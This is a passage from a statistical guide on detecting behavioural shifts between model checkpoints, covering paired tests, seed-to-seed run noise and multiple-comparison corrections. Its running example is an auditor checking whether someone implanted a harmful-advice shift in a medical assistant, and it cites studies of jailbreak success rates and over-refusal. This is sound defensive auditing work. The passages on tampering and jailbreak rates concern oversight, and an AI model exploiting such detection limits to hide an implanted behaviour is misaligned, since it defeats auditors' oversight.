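Kotawala calculated how many items the paired and unpaired formulas require for 40 comparisons among five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four tests from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. The ratio was between 1.60 and 2.75 for half of the comparisons, and the full range was 1.33 to 5.39. These ratios closely match the 1/(1 − r) that the variance formulas predict.

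Miller's sample-size formula is paired, as the covariance inside ω² shows, though Kotawala mistakenly describes it as unpaired. For pass/fail scores with one answer per item, it is the same as the formula Kotawala recommends. The 2.15-fold saving is real, but it is relative to an ordinary unpaired test.

The paired formula was also accurate on real data. For three of the leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala repeatedly drew random samples of the recommended size from the actual results and ran McNemar's test on each. The test was significant in 79.6% to 82.7% of samples, against a target of 80%.

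Of the 40 leaderboard comparisons, 11 had fewer items than the formula requires to detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power. These 11 included all seven comparisons with a difference of two points or less. Card and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that experiments in natural language processing routinely had too little power.

Kotawala also describes an easy mistake that halves the calculated number of items. Suppose two models have rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. An unpaired test needs about 1,470 items per model, and multiplying by 1 − 0.3 gives the correct number for a paired test, about 1,030. Three of the five formulas and programs that Kotawala lists return 736 instead of 1,470, because they account for the noise in only one model's score. Multiplying 736 by 0.7 gives 515, and a paired test with 515 items has a power of about 51%, not 80%. Before relying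 on a calculator, an auditor can enter these two rates and check that it returns about 1,470 items per model.

When related questions form clusters, a paired test can lose its advantage of needing fewer questions. Two models differed by 6.6 points on the 12,032-question exam, and by the basic formula, 433 questions would be enough to detect that. But the difference was concentrated in certain subjects, and when Kotawala treated the exam's 14 subjects as clusters, the requirement rose to 13,621. This correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range that users might ask about, but an auditor interested only in those 14 can leave it out. The same choice would arise if an implanted shift affected the medical assistant's advice about children and little else.

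### When only an unpaired test is possible

A paired test requires both checkpoints' scores on the same items, which the auditor sometimes doesn't have. The developer may have deleted checkpoint A and kept only its average score, or the old items may have leaked into the training data, so that checkpoint B must be tested on new ones. An auditor who grades real conversations before and after an update also has different items for each checkpoint.

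Miller notes that an unpaired test still works in these cases if each average comes with its standard error, even when the two evaluations used different random subsets of the questions. The questions must come from the same source, because if users began asking harder medical questions after the update, the rate of harmful advice could rise without any change in the model.

The auditor may have only the two average scores, even though both checkpoints answered the same questions. The unpaired standard error is then too large if the checkpoints' scores are positively correlated across questions. A significant result is still valid, but the test misses some shifts that a paired test would have found. Kübler and colleagues give the example of two models with accuracies near 50% that disagree on 10% of questions. The unpaired variance is five times the paired variance, so the unpaired minimum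 detectable effect is about 2.2 times as large.

The easiest precaution is for the developer to store A's answer to every question, not just the scores. An auditor can then pair those answers with B's later and have the same grader score both sets.

### Minimum detectable effects at different base rates

The next table shows the MDE in percentage points for pass/fail metrics that are at 1%, 10% or 50% at checkpoint A. The figures are for a rise in the metric, with one answer per item and independent items. The paired figures also assume a correlation of 0.5. For the unpaired test, the item counts are per checkpoint.

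| Items | 1%, unpaired | 1%, paired | 10%, unpaired | 10%, paired | 50%, unpaired | 50%, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Halving the minimum detectable effect takes about four times as many items. If the two checkpoints' scores on the same items have a correlation of 0.5, using a paired test has roughly the same effect as doubling the number of items in an unpaired test.

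Rare behaviors have the smallest minimum detectable effects in percentage points but the largest relative to the base rate. With 2,000 items per checkpoint, an unpaired test can reliably detect a rise from 50% to 54.4%, a relative increase of less than a tenth. At a base rate of 1%, the rate must more than double before the test can reliably detect the change. Detecting a relative increase of one fifth with an unpaired test takes about 385 items per checkpoint at a base rate of 50%, 3,840 at 10%, and 42,700 at 1%.

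An auditor looking for a rare but serious behavior is therefore usually better off writing questions that provoke it more often than relying on a broad sample of ordinary questions, as long as the auditor reports the result as a rate on those questions and not as a rate for ordinary users. A change that appears on only a few prompts is also hard to detect, because most items don't show it.

All these figures are for a single metric tested at the 5% level. Testing many metrics requires a stricter level and therefore more items.

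### Small samples

The formulas above rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) to treat the measured difference as following a bell curve, which is a good approximation when there are many items and neither outcome is very rare. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how this approximation fails on small samples. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a single model and 100 questions, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The intervals were also too narrow in small paired comparisons.

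The paper's title warns against the approximation for fewer than a few hundred questions, but Bowyer and colleagues deliberately set no exact cutoff. The number needed depends on the case, and for an auditor it depends heavily on the base rate. If the true rate of harmful advice is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 questions will draw no harmful answers. The usual standard error is then zero, as if the rate were known perfectly. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single model, runs from 0% to 3.7% in that case. For paired comparisons they recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the correlation.

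For pass/fail scores, the exact version of McNemar's test avoids the large-sample approximation, but it cannot reach significance without a minimum number of disagreements, meaning items that one checkpoint passes and the other fails. If all the disagreements go in the same direction, five give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is not significant at the 5% level, while six give 3.1%. Sethi (2026) points out in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that with 60 tasks, six disagreements amount to a difference of 10 percentage points, so no smaller measured difference can be significant.

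Even a true shift of 10 points is hard to detect with 60 tasks. Sethi calculates that the power is 56%, and that reaching 80% would take 78 tasks. For a true shift of five points, the power is 8%, and the auditor would need 157 tasks to reach 80%. These estimates are optimistic because Sethi assumes that no task changes in the opposite direction.

A significant result can also be impossible from the start if too few of checkpoint A's responses could change in the suspected direction. Sethi studied methods for correcting a model's wrong answers on 60 problems, only four of which the model had got wrong. Even a method that fixed all four and left every right answer unchanged would have had a p-value of 12.5%. Similarly, an auditor who suspects that B refuses too many requests can't show it with 60 requests if A already refuses 56 of them.

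The exact test is somewhat conservative. In simulations with 500 items, where the formula predicted 80% power, Kotawala found a median power of 76% for the exact test and 79% for the ordinary McNemar test. The mid-p test is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed result. It also reached 79%, and its false-positive rate stayed within one percentage point of 5%. The choice of test matters only in borderline cases. In one leaderboard comparison, for example, the disagreements split 295 to 249, which gave a p-value of 4.9% by the ordinary test and 5.4% by the exact one. The auditor should choose the test before looking at the data, so that a borderline result can't influence the choice.

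Small paired tests sometimes produce no disagreements at all. The paired standard error is then zero, which, taken at face value, would mean that the checkpoints behave identically. Sethi instead uses a 95% upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n independent items. With 60 items the bound is 4.9%, so B's rate of harmful advice could still be nearly five points higher than A's.

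## Variation between training runs

Two training runs from checkpoint A with the same data and recipe but different training seeds produce models that behave a little differently. In most post-training, the seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any weights that the method adds. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and each adjustment depends on the current weights, so a different first batch changes the later adjustments too. Both runs usually fit the training data about equally well, but the data constrain the model less on questions unlike the training examples, so the rate of harmful advice on those questions can differ.

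Reusing the same seed doesn't prevent this. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started three pre-training runs from identical weights, with the same seed and settings. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between any two runs. The probable cause is the rounding effect described earlier. A new seed is therefore just a convenient way for an auditor to get a new run, and τ covers everything that varies between runs.

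### The smallest shift that any number of items can detect

As noted earlier, adding items reduces evaluation noise but not run noise. Let σ_D² be the variance, across items, of the difference between the two checkpoints' measured scores. With n independent items, evaluation noise has a variance of σ_D²/n. Run noise is independent of it, so the variances add:

B trained onward from a fixed A: Var(D) = σ_D²/n + τ²

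A and B from separate runs: Var(D) = σ_D²/n + 2τ²

The separate-runs formula applies if, for example, a developer starts from the same base model and repeats post-training for each release. Each checkpoint then has its own run noise, and the formula assumes the noise is equally large for both.

As n grows, σ_D²/n shrinks toward zero, but the τ terms don't change. The MDE is 2.8 standard errors, so it can't fall below 2.8τ when A is fixed, or 2.8 × √2 × τ (about 4.0τ) with separate runs.

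With 1,160 shared questions, the medical assistant's paired test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%. The evaluation noise was 0.71 points. If τ is one point, the standard error becomes √(0.71² + 1²), or 1.23 points, and the power falls to 37%. The table shows other values of τ, assuming that A is fixed and the auditor knows τ and the ordinary effect of the update.

| τ (points) | Power with 1,160 items | Power with unlimited items | Items needed for 80% power |
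|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 1,160 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 100% | 1,320 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 98% | 2,280 |
| 1 | 37% | 52% | impossible |
| 2 | 16% | 17% | impossible |

More items are useful while evaluation noise is larger than τ or similar to it. Beyond that point they add almost nothing.

An auditor who ignores run noise will get false alarms instead of low power. Suppose nobody tampered with B, the update has no average effect, and τ is one point. A test that allows only for evaluation noise would flag about a quarter of these updates if it used 1,160 items, and 64% if it used 10,000.

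### Measured run noise

Chang and colleagues provide the most useful estimate of τ for a safety metric, because they trained many models and sampled enough answers to leave little evaluation noise. They started with one-billion-parameter base models that other researchers had pre-trained on 25 data sets, with three seeds each. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time, making 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training) 20 times, and a grader model counted the answers that weren't refusals.

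A single model's non-refusal rate typically differed by 3.4 percentage points from the average for its pre-training data. Some of this variation came from the pre-training run, which doesn't matter when A is fixed. Chang and colleagues attribute 32% of the variance between models to the pre-training run, 19% to the post-training seed and the rest to the data. These figures imply that the post-training seed alone produced a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. An auditor of such a model couldn't reliably detect an implanted shift smaller than about six points, even with unlimited prompts. The real run noise may be somewhat larger, because the grader missed many refusals and such errors usually shrink differences between models.

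The pattern of which prompts succeed is much more stable than the overall success rate. Per-prompt success rates had a correlation of 0.98 between two models that shared a base model, but only 0.81 between models from separate pre-training runs on the same data. Repeating the pre-training with the original seed raised the correlation only to 0.84. Pairing therefore works much better when B was trained from A than when they come from different pre-training runs.

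Metrics that depend on extremes are less reliable. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 67% of pairs with a shared base. Of the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten, only 75% did so for the other model. The average success rate over all prompts is therefore a better audit metric than the success rate of the best attack.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports even larger variation in one small model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless data sets of 14,624 examples, repeated each run with five training seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

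That range appears to come from tests at temperature 0.7, so it includes sampling noise. Five draws from a normal distribution have an average range of 2.3 standard deviations, so a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Sampling 440 answers contributes a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of at least 3.3 points for variation between training runs. The standard deviation for a typical condition is probably smaller, since this was the widest range among many conditions.

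Sampling noise also complicates the results in *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026), which tested training data meant to make Qwen3-8B refuse manipulative political requests. The study trained the model on three versions of the data, with two seeds each, and sampled answers at temperature 0.6. Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, varied most, differing by up to 8.0 points between seeds. However, that metric uses only 250 prompts, so the standard error of the difference from sampling alone could be as high as 4.5 points.

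Their results for the political requests are better evidence of run noise, because that test has 6,000 prompts. When the training data mixed refusals with ordinary helpful answers, the two seeds gave refusal rates of 78.0% and 74.0%, a gap about five times its sampling error. When the data contained only refusals, the rates were 83.7% and 83.4%. Two runs can agree by luck, but the contrast suggests τ may depend on the recipe even for the same model and metric.

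The largest model in these studies is a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen that uses about 4 billion parameters for each token. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned it to reason in Greek with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The study trained one configuration with three seeds and tested it on 1,000 questions without random sampling of answers.

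| Training seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median words of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

The average score varied by 7.7 points between runs, more than the effect of any data or recipe change that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured by comparing single runs. The language of the reasoning did not change, and its length changed only moderately. Compliance with the requested format was the least stable behavior, and the run that complied least also had the lowest logic score. The logic score fell mainly because the model answered "unknown" to true statements. Changing the seed cut the share of true statements it recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. An auditor could easily mistake such a change for tampering.

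Kirouane and Petrocheilos got a clear result about their recipes only when they compared many runs. Six models trained only on reasoning examples scored 6.9 points higher on average than nine that were then also trained on ordinary conversations, although the two groups also used somewhat different versions of the data. They estimate that detecting a 3.2-point difference with 90% power would take about 40 seeds per recipe.

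Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose a percentage, with and without first asking whether it wanted more than 74%, and compared the answers. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each. On average, the bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

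A new seed also changes individual answers, even when average accuracy barely changes. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained the older language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a point across seeds, but any two models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

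The next table gives rough values of τ and the resulting floor when A is fixed. The values for the political requests still include a little sampling noise.

| Study and metric | Model size (parameters) | Estimated τ (points) | Floor, 2.8τ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, jailbreak prompts answered | 1 billion | 2.1 | 6 |
| Fraser and colleagues, unsafe requests fulfilled (most extreme case) | 1 billion | 3.3–3.9 | 9–11 |
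| López-Ávila and colleagues, political requests refused | 8 billion | 0.2–2.9 | 0.6–8 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, average score | 35 billion | 4.4 | 12 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, missing answer lines | 35 billion | 20 | 57 |

The most stable metrics in these studies were often close to 0% or 100%, where they had little room to vary. For example, all three Greek models reasoned in Greek almost all the time. Refusal rates and format compliance varied more, and a metric in the middle of its range can move by several points when only the seed changes.

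Almost all this evidence comes from small open models, most of them trained with LoRA. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, but OpenAI's interface seems to add its own safety measures, which makes the results hard to interpret. None of these seed comparisons includes reinforcement learning, where random sampling during training could make τ larger. An auditor of a frontier model should therefore measure τ rather than take it from this table.

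### Estimating run noise from clean reruns

An auditor can estimate τ and the update's ordinary effect from R clean reruns:

1. Train R models from A on trusted data with the documented recipe, each with a new training seed. Test them and B on the same items with the same grader.
2. Compute each rerun's average score, then the variance of these R averages, dividing by R − 1. Call it s².
3. For each pair of reruns, compute the variance of their item-by-item differences and divide by the number of items. Average this over all pairs and halve it. The result, e², is the evaluation noise in one rerun's average. (If the items form clusters, use the clustered calculation.)
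4. Subtract e² from s² to estimate τ². If the result is negative, use zero.

Suppose five reruns of the medical assistant have harmful-advice rates of 8.8%, 11.0%, 9.6%, 11.4% and 10.2% on the 1,160 questions. The mean is 10.2%, and s² is 1.10, so s is 1.05 points. If the reruns' scores correlate at 0.7, e² is about 0.23. That leaves 0.87 for τ², so the estimate of τ is 0.93 points.

Five runs leave this estimate very uncertain. The 95% interval for τ is roughly 0.4 to 3.0 points, so the smallest detectable shift could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points. Estimates from three runs are even more uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three seeds, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

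The test of B has to allow for this uncertainty. The auditor subtracts the reruns' mean from B's score and divides by s rather than the estimate of τ, because B's score also contains evaluation noise. If B is another clean run and run noise is normally distributed, this ratio divided by √(1 + 1/R) follows Student's t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1/R accounts for the error in the reruns' mean. With five reruns, the 5% threshold is 2.78 × √1.2, or about 3.0 estimated standard deviations.

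| Clean reruns | Difference needed for significance (estimated standard deviations) | MDE (true standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 20 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 2.8 |

In the example, B's rate of 12% is only 1.7 estimated standard deviations above the reruns' mean, and it would have to exceed 13.4% to be significant. If the true τ is one point, the MDE for 1,160 items is about 7.2 points with three reruns and 4.6 with five. Going from three reruns to five lowers the MDE far more than going from ten to twenty.

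These thresholds assume that run noise follows a bell curve, and the Greek fine-tunes give reason to doubt that. Two of the three runs scored almost the same, and the third scored nearly eight points lower. If the low run had been the suspect checkpoint and the other two its clean reruns, the difference would have been 54 estimated standard deviations, above the threshold of 15.6, and the test would have flagged a model that nobody had tampered with. Choosing the low run after seeing the scores exaggerates the problem, but occasional failed runs are plausible, and two or three reruns can't show how common they are.

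### The cost of reruns and some substitutes

Repeating post-training takes much less compute than repeating pre-training. Chang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models took about 30 hours per post-training run on a single Nvidia H200 processor, compared with about 745 hours for pre-training. Testing a model took less than two hours. Five clean reruns with their tests would therefore take about 160 processor-hours, or 20 hours on a standard machine with eight processors.

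If compute grew in proportion to model size, a model 100 times larger would need about 3,000 processor-hours per rerun on the same data, which a large developer could afford. Frontier post-training probably takes much more compute, because it uses more data and long stages of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, however, cost Fraser and colleagues only $17 to $38 per run, so a company that customizes a model this way can easily afford ten reruns.

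The reruns should use B's software settings, because the effect of a different setting could look like an implanted shift. Chang and colleagues tried several ways of dividing a model's training data structures among processors, and one of them gave a higher training loss at 44 of 48 steps.

When full reruns are too expensive, the auditor can estimate τ in other ways, each of which needs a further assumption.

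The auditor can estimate variation between runs by repeating the training recipe on a smaller model from the same family, assuming that the variation is similar at both sizes. This assumption has limited support. Chang and colleagues found that at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, two models with a shared base agreed about equally well on which prompts succeed. But they measured correlation across prompts rather than variation in the overall success rate, and one billion parameters is still very small.

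A scaled-down training recipe can recover most of the original's accuracy gain without reproducing its other behavior, so its variation between runs may differ too. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA and cut one data set from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models achieved at least 85% of the original fine-tuning's improvement on MMLU, but their average bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original models, at 0.49 and 0.59.

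**Neighboring checkpoints.** Developers often save several checkpoints during a run, and measuring how their scores vary takes little extra compute. Using this variation to estimate τ assumes that a model changes as much between saves as it does between runs. Neighboring checkpoints share most of their training history, so they will probably vary less than separate runs would. Training can also move the score steadily in one direction. Fraser and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each pass through the data, and in some conditions harmfulness kept rising from one checkpoint to the next. Neighbors of B can't replace clean reruns as a reference, because they may contain the same implanted shift.

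**Earlier updates.** A developer that trains every routine update twice builds up an estimate of τ over time, with each pair of runs adding one degree of freedom. After ten updates, an auditor with two clean reruns of the latest one would need a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations instead of 15.6. This assumes that τ is the same for every update, which the results of López-Ávila and colleagues suggest may be false, so the auditor should pool only updates with similar recipes. Training each update twice is probably the best option for a developer that can do one extra run per update but not five at once.

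## The penalty for monitoring many metrics

An auditor rarely knows in advance which behavior someone might have changed, so they have to test many. If they test 100 independent metrics at the 5% level and none has changed, five will show a significant difference on average, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With ten metrics, it is 40%. One significant result among 100 metrics is therefore almost no evidence of tampering.

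The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each metric. This reduces false alarms but also reduces the power to detect a real shift.

### Four corrections applied to the same results

The table shows p-values for five of the medical assistant's metrics. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if nothing had changed. The first p-value comes from the 46-to-23 split in the McNemar example, and the others are invented. The column for each correction shows the threshold that the p-value has to meet.

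| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Missing safety warnings | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Flattery | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Refusal of safe questions | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| Political lean | 0.600 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

**Bonferroni** divides the 5% by the number of metrics, so a metric passes only if its p-value is at most 0.01, and harmful advice is the only one that does. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm, at or below 5% however the metrics are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

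**Holm** tests the p-values from smallest to largest, comparing each with 5% divided by the number of metrics not yet flagged. It flags harmful advice at 0.05/5 and missing warnings at 0.05/4. Flattery misses the 0.05/3 threshold, so the procedure stops with two metrics flagged. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. If k metrics are unchanged, the first false alarm can only occur while all k are unflagged, when the threshold is at most 0.05/k. Holm flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only real advantage is that its fixed threshold makes it easier to plan the number of items.

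**Benjamini–Hochberg** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/5, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/5, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value that passes, then flags that metric and every metric with a smaller p-value. Here the largest passing p-value belongs to refusal of safe questions, so the auditor flags four metrics. The auditor would still have flagged flattery if its p-value had been 0.031, just above its own threshold.

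This procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged metrics. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, uses it with adjusted p-values. Each p-value is multiplied by the number of tests and divided by its rank, and the adjusted value is the smallest result at that rank or any later one. In the table, this gives 0.03 for the first three metrics, 0.0475 for the fourth and 0.60 for the fifth. The 5% is an average over many audits, so the share of false alarms in a single audit can be much larger. The guarantee also requires the metrics to be independent or positively related in a certain way. A stricter version covers any relationship, but for 100 metrics it divides every threshold by 5.2.

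**Westfall and Young's** method uses the item scores to work out how often the smallest p-value would be this low by chance:

1. For each question, decide at random whether to swap A's and B's scores. Make the same swap for all five metrics.
2. Recompute the five p-values and record the smallest.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at or below the real 0.008 is the adjusted p-value for harmful advice.
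4. Set harmful advice aside and do the same for missing warnings, using the smallest p-value among the remaining four metrics. Continue down the list, never letting an adjusted p-value fall below the one before it.

If the test statistics of every pair of metrics have a correlation of 0.5, the adjusted p-value is about 0.048 for flattery and about 0.07 for refusal. The method therefore flags three metrics, one more than Holm, and like Holm it controls the family-wise error rate. It assumes that A's and B's scores on a question would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. When questions form clusters, the auditor should swap A's and B's scores for a whole cluster at once.

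### The price in power

A stricter threshold raises the MDE. Bonferroni replaces the 1.96 in the MDE formula with a larger number and leaves the 0.84 for 80% power unchanged. The last two columns apply this to the medical assistant's paired test for a rise from 10% to 12%.

| Metrics | Threshold (standard errors) | MDE multiplied by | Items multiplied by | Items per metric | Power with 1,160 items |
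|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1 | 1 | 1,160 | 80% |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1,970 | 50% |
| 100 | 3.48 | 1.54 | 2.38 | 2,760 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 1.75 | 3.06 | 3,550 | 10% |

An auditor who adds metrics without adding items soon loses most of the test's power. To keep the same power, each metric needs only about 800 more items for every tenfold increase in the number of metrics.

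Adding items doesn't reduce run noise. When an auditor monitors 100 metrics instead of one, the smallest shift they can reliably attribute to something other than the training seed rises from 2.8τ to 4.3τ, even if τ is known exactly. The penalty is far larger with only a few clean reruns, because Student's t distribution has heavy tails. The difference needed for significance rises from 3.0 to 11.3 estimated standard deviations with five reruns, and from 2.4 to 5.5 with ten. An auditor who wants to compare many metrics against clean reruns therefore needs many reruns, or estimates of τ pooled from earlier updates.

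Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusions drawn from public leaderboards. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of items needed by 2.11, which raises the number of comparisons with too few items from 11 to 14. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction.

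Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed the MMLU scores of nine models from a table that Meta published with Llama 3. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. All three would have been significant without the correction, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03.

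This is weak evidence that the ranking is unreliable. Only the models' total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test and therefore describes the three gaps as an upper bound. In a paired test, all three gaps would be significant if the models' scores on the same questions had a correlation of only about 0.1. Wang found a typical correlation of about 0.5. An auditor who has both checkpoints' item scores can often use pairing to regain most of the power lost to the correction.

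### Correlated metrics

Bonferroni's guarantee covers the worst case, in which false alarms on different metrics never coincide. If 100 metrics were copies of one metric, their false alarms would always coincide, and testing each at 5% would give a family-wise error rate of 5%. The Bonferroni correction would still require testing each at 0.05%, for no benefit.

Real metrics are somewhere in between. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs without correction. At least one false alarm occurred in 19% of the simulations, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests. With a Bonferroni correction, the rate was 4.2%, slightly below the permitted 5%.

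Westfall and Young's shuffles preserve these correlations because each swap affects all of a question's scores together. When metrics are correlated, the smallest p-value in the shuffled data is less extreme, so the threshold is looser. The test then needs fewer items, but the reduction is modest unless the metrics nearly duplicate one another. For 100 metrics whose test statistics all have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the medical assistant's test needs about 2,530 items instead of 2,760. At a correlation of 0.9, it needs about 1,820.

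Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a related method by Romano and Wolf in simulations of small evaluations. The method performed well, but Arawjo recommends it only for 30 items or more because it is unstable with fewer.

The shuffles only help if the metrics share questions. If flattery and refusal have separate question sets, their evaluation noise is independent, and the result will be close to Bonferroni's. The shuffles also don't capture run noise. The auditor could shuffle whole models instead, but with five clean reruns there are only six ways to label one model as the suspect, so no p-value could be below one sixth.

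### Which error rate suits an auditor

A family-wise guarantee is appropriate when a single flag has serious consequences, such as accusing an employee or cancelling a release. An auditor who is mainly worried about missing a shift can tolerate more false alarms, as long as each one takes little effort to check.

Controlling the false discovery rate helps least when someone has changed only one behavior. If one metric among 100 has shifted, its p-value usually has to be below 0.05/100, as with Bonferroni. The thresholds loosen only when many metrics have small p-values, which an ordinary update can cause by itself. If the update has clearly changed 40 of the 100 metrics, the auditor will flag any other metric with a p-value below about 0.02. All 40 count as correct discoveries even if none of them reflects tampering, because the procedure limits only false claims of change.

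The auditor can protect the most important metric by dividing the 5% unequally, for example by giving half of it to harmful advice and splitting the rest among the other 99 metrics. Harmful advice would then need about 1,400 items instead of 2,760, while each of the others would need about 3,000.

The auditor has to choose these shares, and the set of metrics the correction covers, before seeing any p-values. Kotawala also fixes the set in advance, and Chandrahas corrects for every comparison made, not just those reported. Testing 20 metrics in five languages means running 100 tests, even if the auditor reports only the three that look worrying. Repeating the tests on every new checkpoint adds more chances of a false alarm.

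### Screening loosely and confirming on fresh items

A two-stage design uses a loose threshold to find suspicious metrics and a strict one to confirm them. For the medical assistant, with 100 metrics that each have their own questions, it could work like this:

1. Test each metric at the 10% level on its own 1,160 questions, which both checkpoints answer. A two-point shift has an 88% chance of passing this screen. About ten unchanged metrics will also pass by chance.
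2. Write or draw new questions for the roughly 11 metrics that passed, about 2,600 for each.
3. Test these metrics on the new questions alone, with a Bonferroni correction for 11 tests. A two-point shift that passed the screen has a 91% chance of passing again.

The overall power is 0.88 × 0.91, or 80%. The family-wise error rate after the second stage is at most 5%, because the new questions are independent of those used to select the metrics. The design uses about 145,000 questions, compared with 276,000 for testing every metric once with a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests.

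The confirmation test must not reuse the screening results. Metrics pass the screen partly because chance raised their measured differences, so counting those differences again would make false alarms look real.

If all 100 metrics are scored on the same answers, the two stages together need about 3,760 questions, while a single test needs only 2,760. The auditor should then run one larger test, preferably with Westfall and Young's correction. Another option is an omnibus test of whether anything changed across all the metrics together.

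Testing on fresh questions removes false alarms caused by evaluation noise but not those caused by run noise, so the auditor still has to compare the confirmed metrics with clean reruns. Screening helps here too, because correcting for two or three confirmed metrics raises the threshold far less than correcting for 100.

### What a developer reports

Developers publish their own model comparisons in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, includes an automated behavioral audit. One model prompts the model under test in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another scores the transcripts. The card lists 60 metrics, from fraud and flattery to warmth, and compares Mythos 5.1 with earlier models, including Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

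The charts show a 95% confidence interval for each model's average score, which is better than common practice. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics. However, the audit section describes no correction for the number of metrics. If all 60 metrics were independent and unchanged, testing each at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms for every earlier model in the comparison.

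Counting a difference only when the two intervals don't overlap is stricter than testing at the 5% level. For independent intervals of equal width, the false-positive rate is about 0.6%, or one false alarm for every three checkpoint comparisons with 60 metrics each. That rate is still about seven times the Bonferroni limit of 0.08% per metric, and the non-overlap rule gives up the power of a paired test.

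The audit's design allows a better analysis. All the models face the same scenarios, so their scores can be paired. The grader scores every transcript on nearly all the metrics, so Westfall and Young's shuffles would capture the correlations between metrics. Publishing just the paired p-values would let readers apply the Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction themselves.

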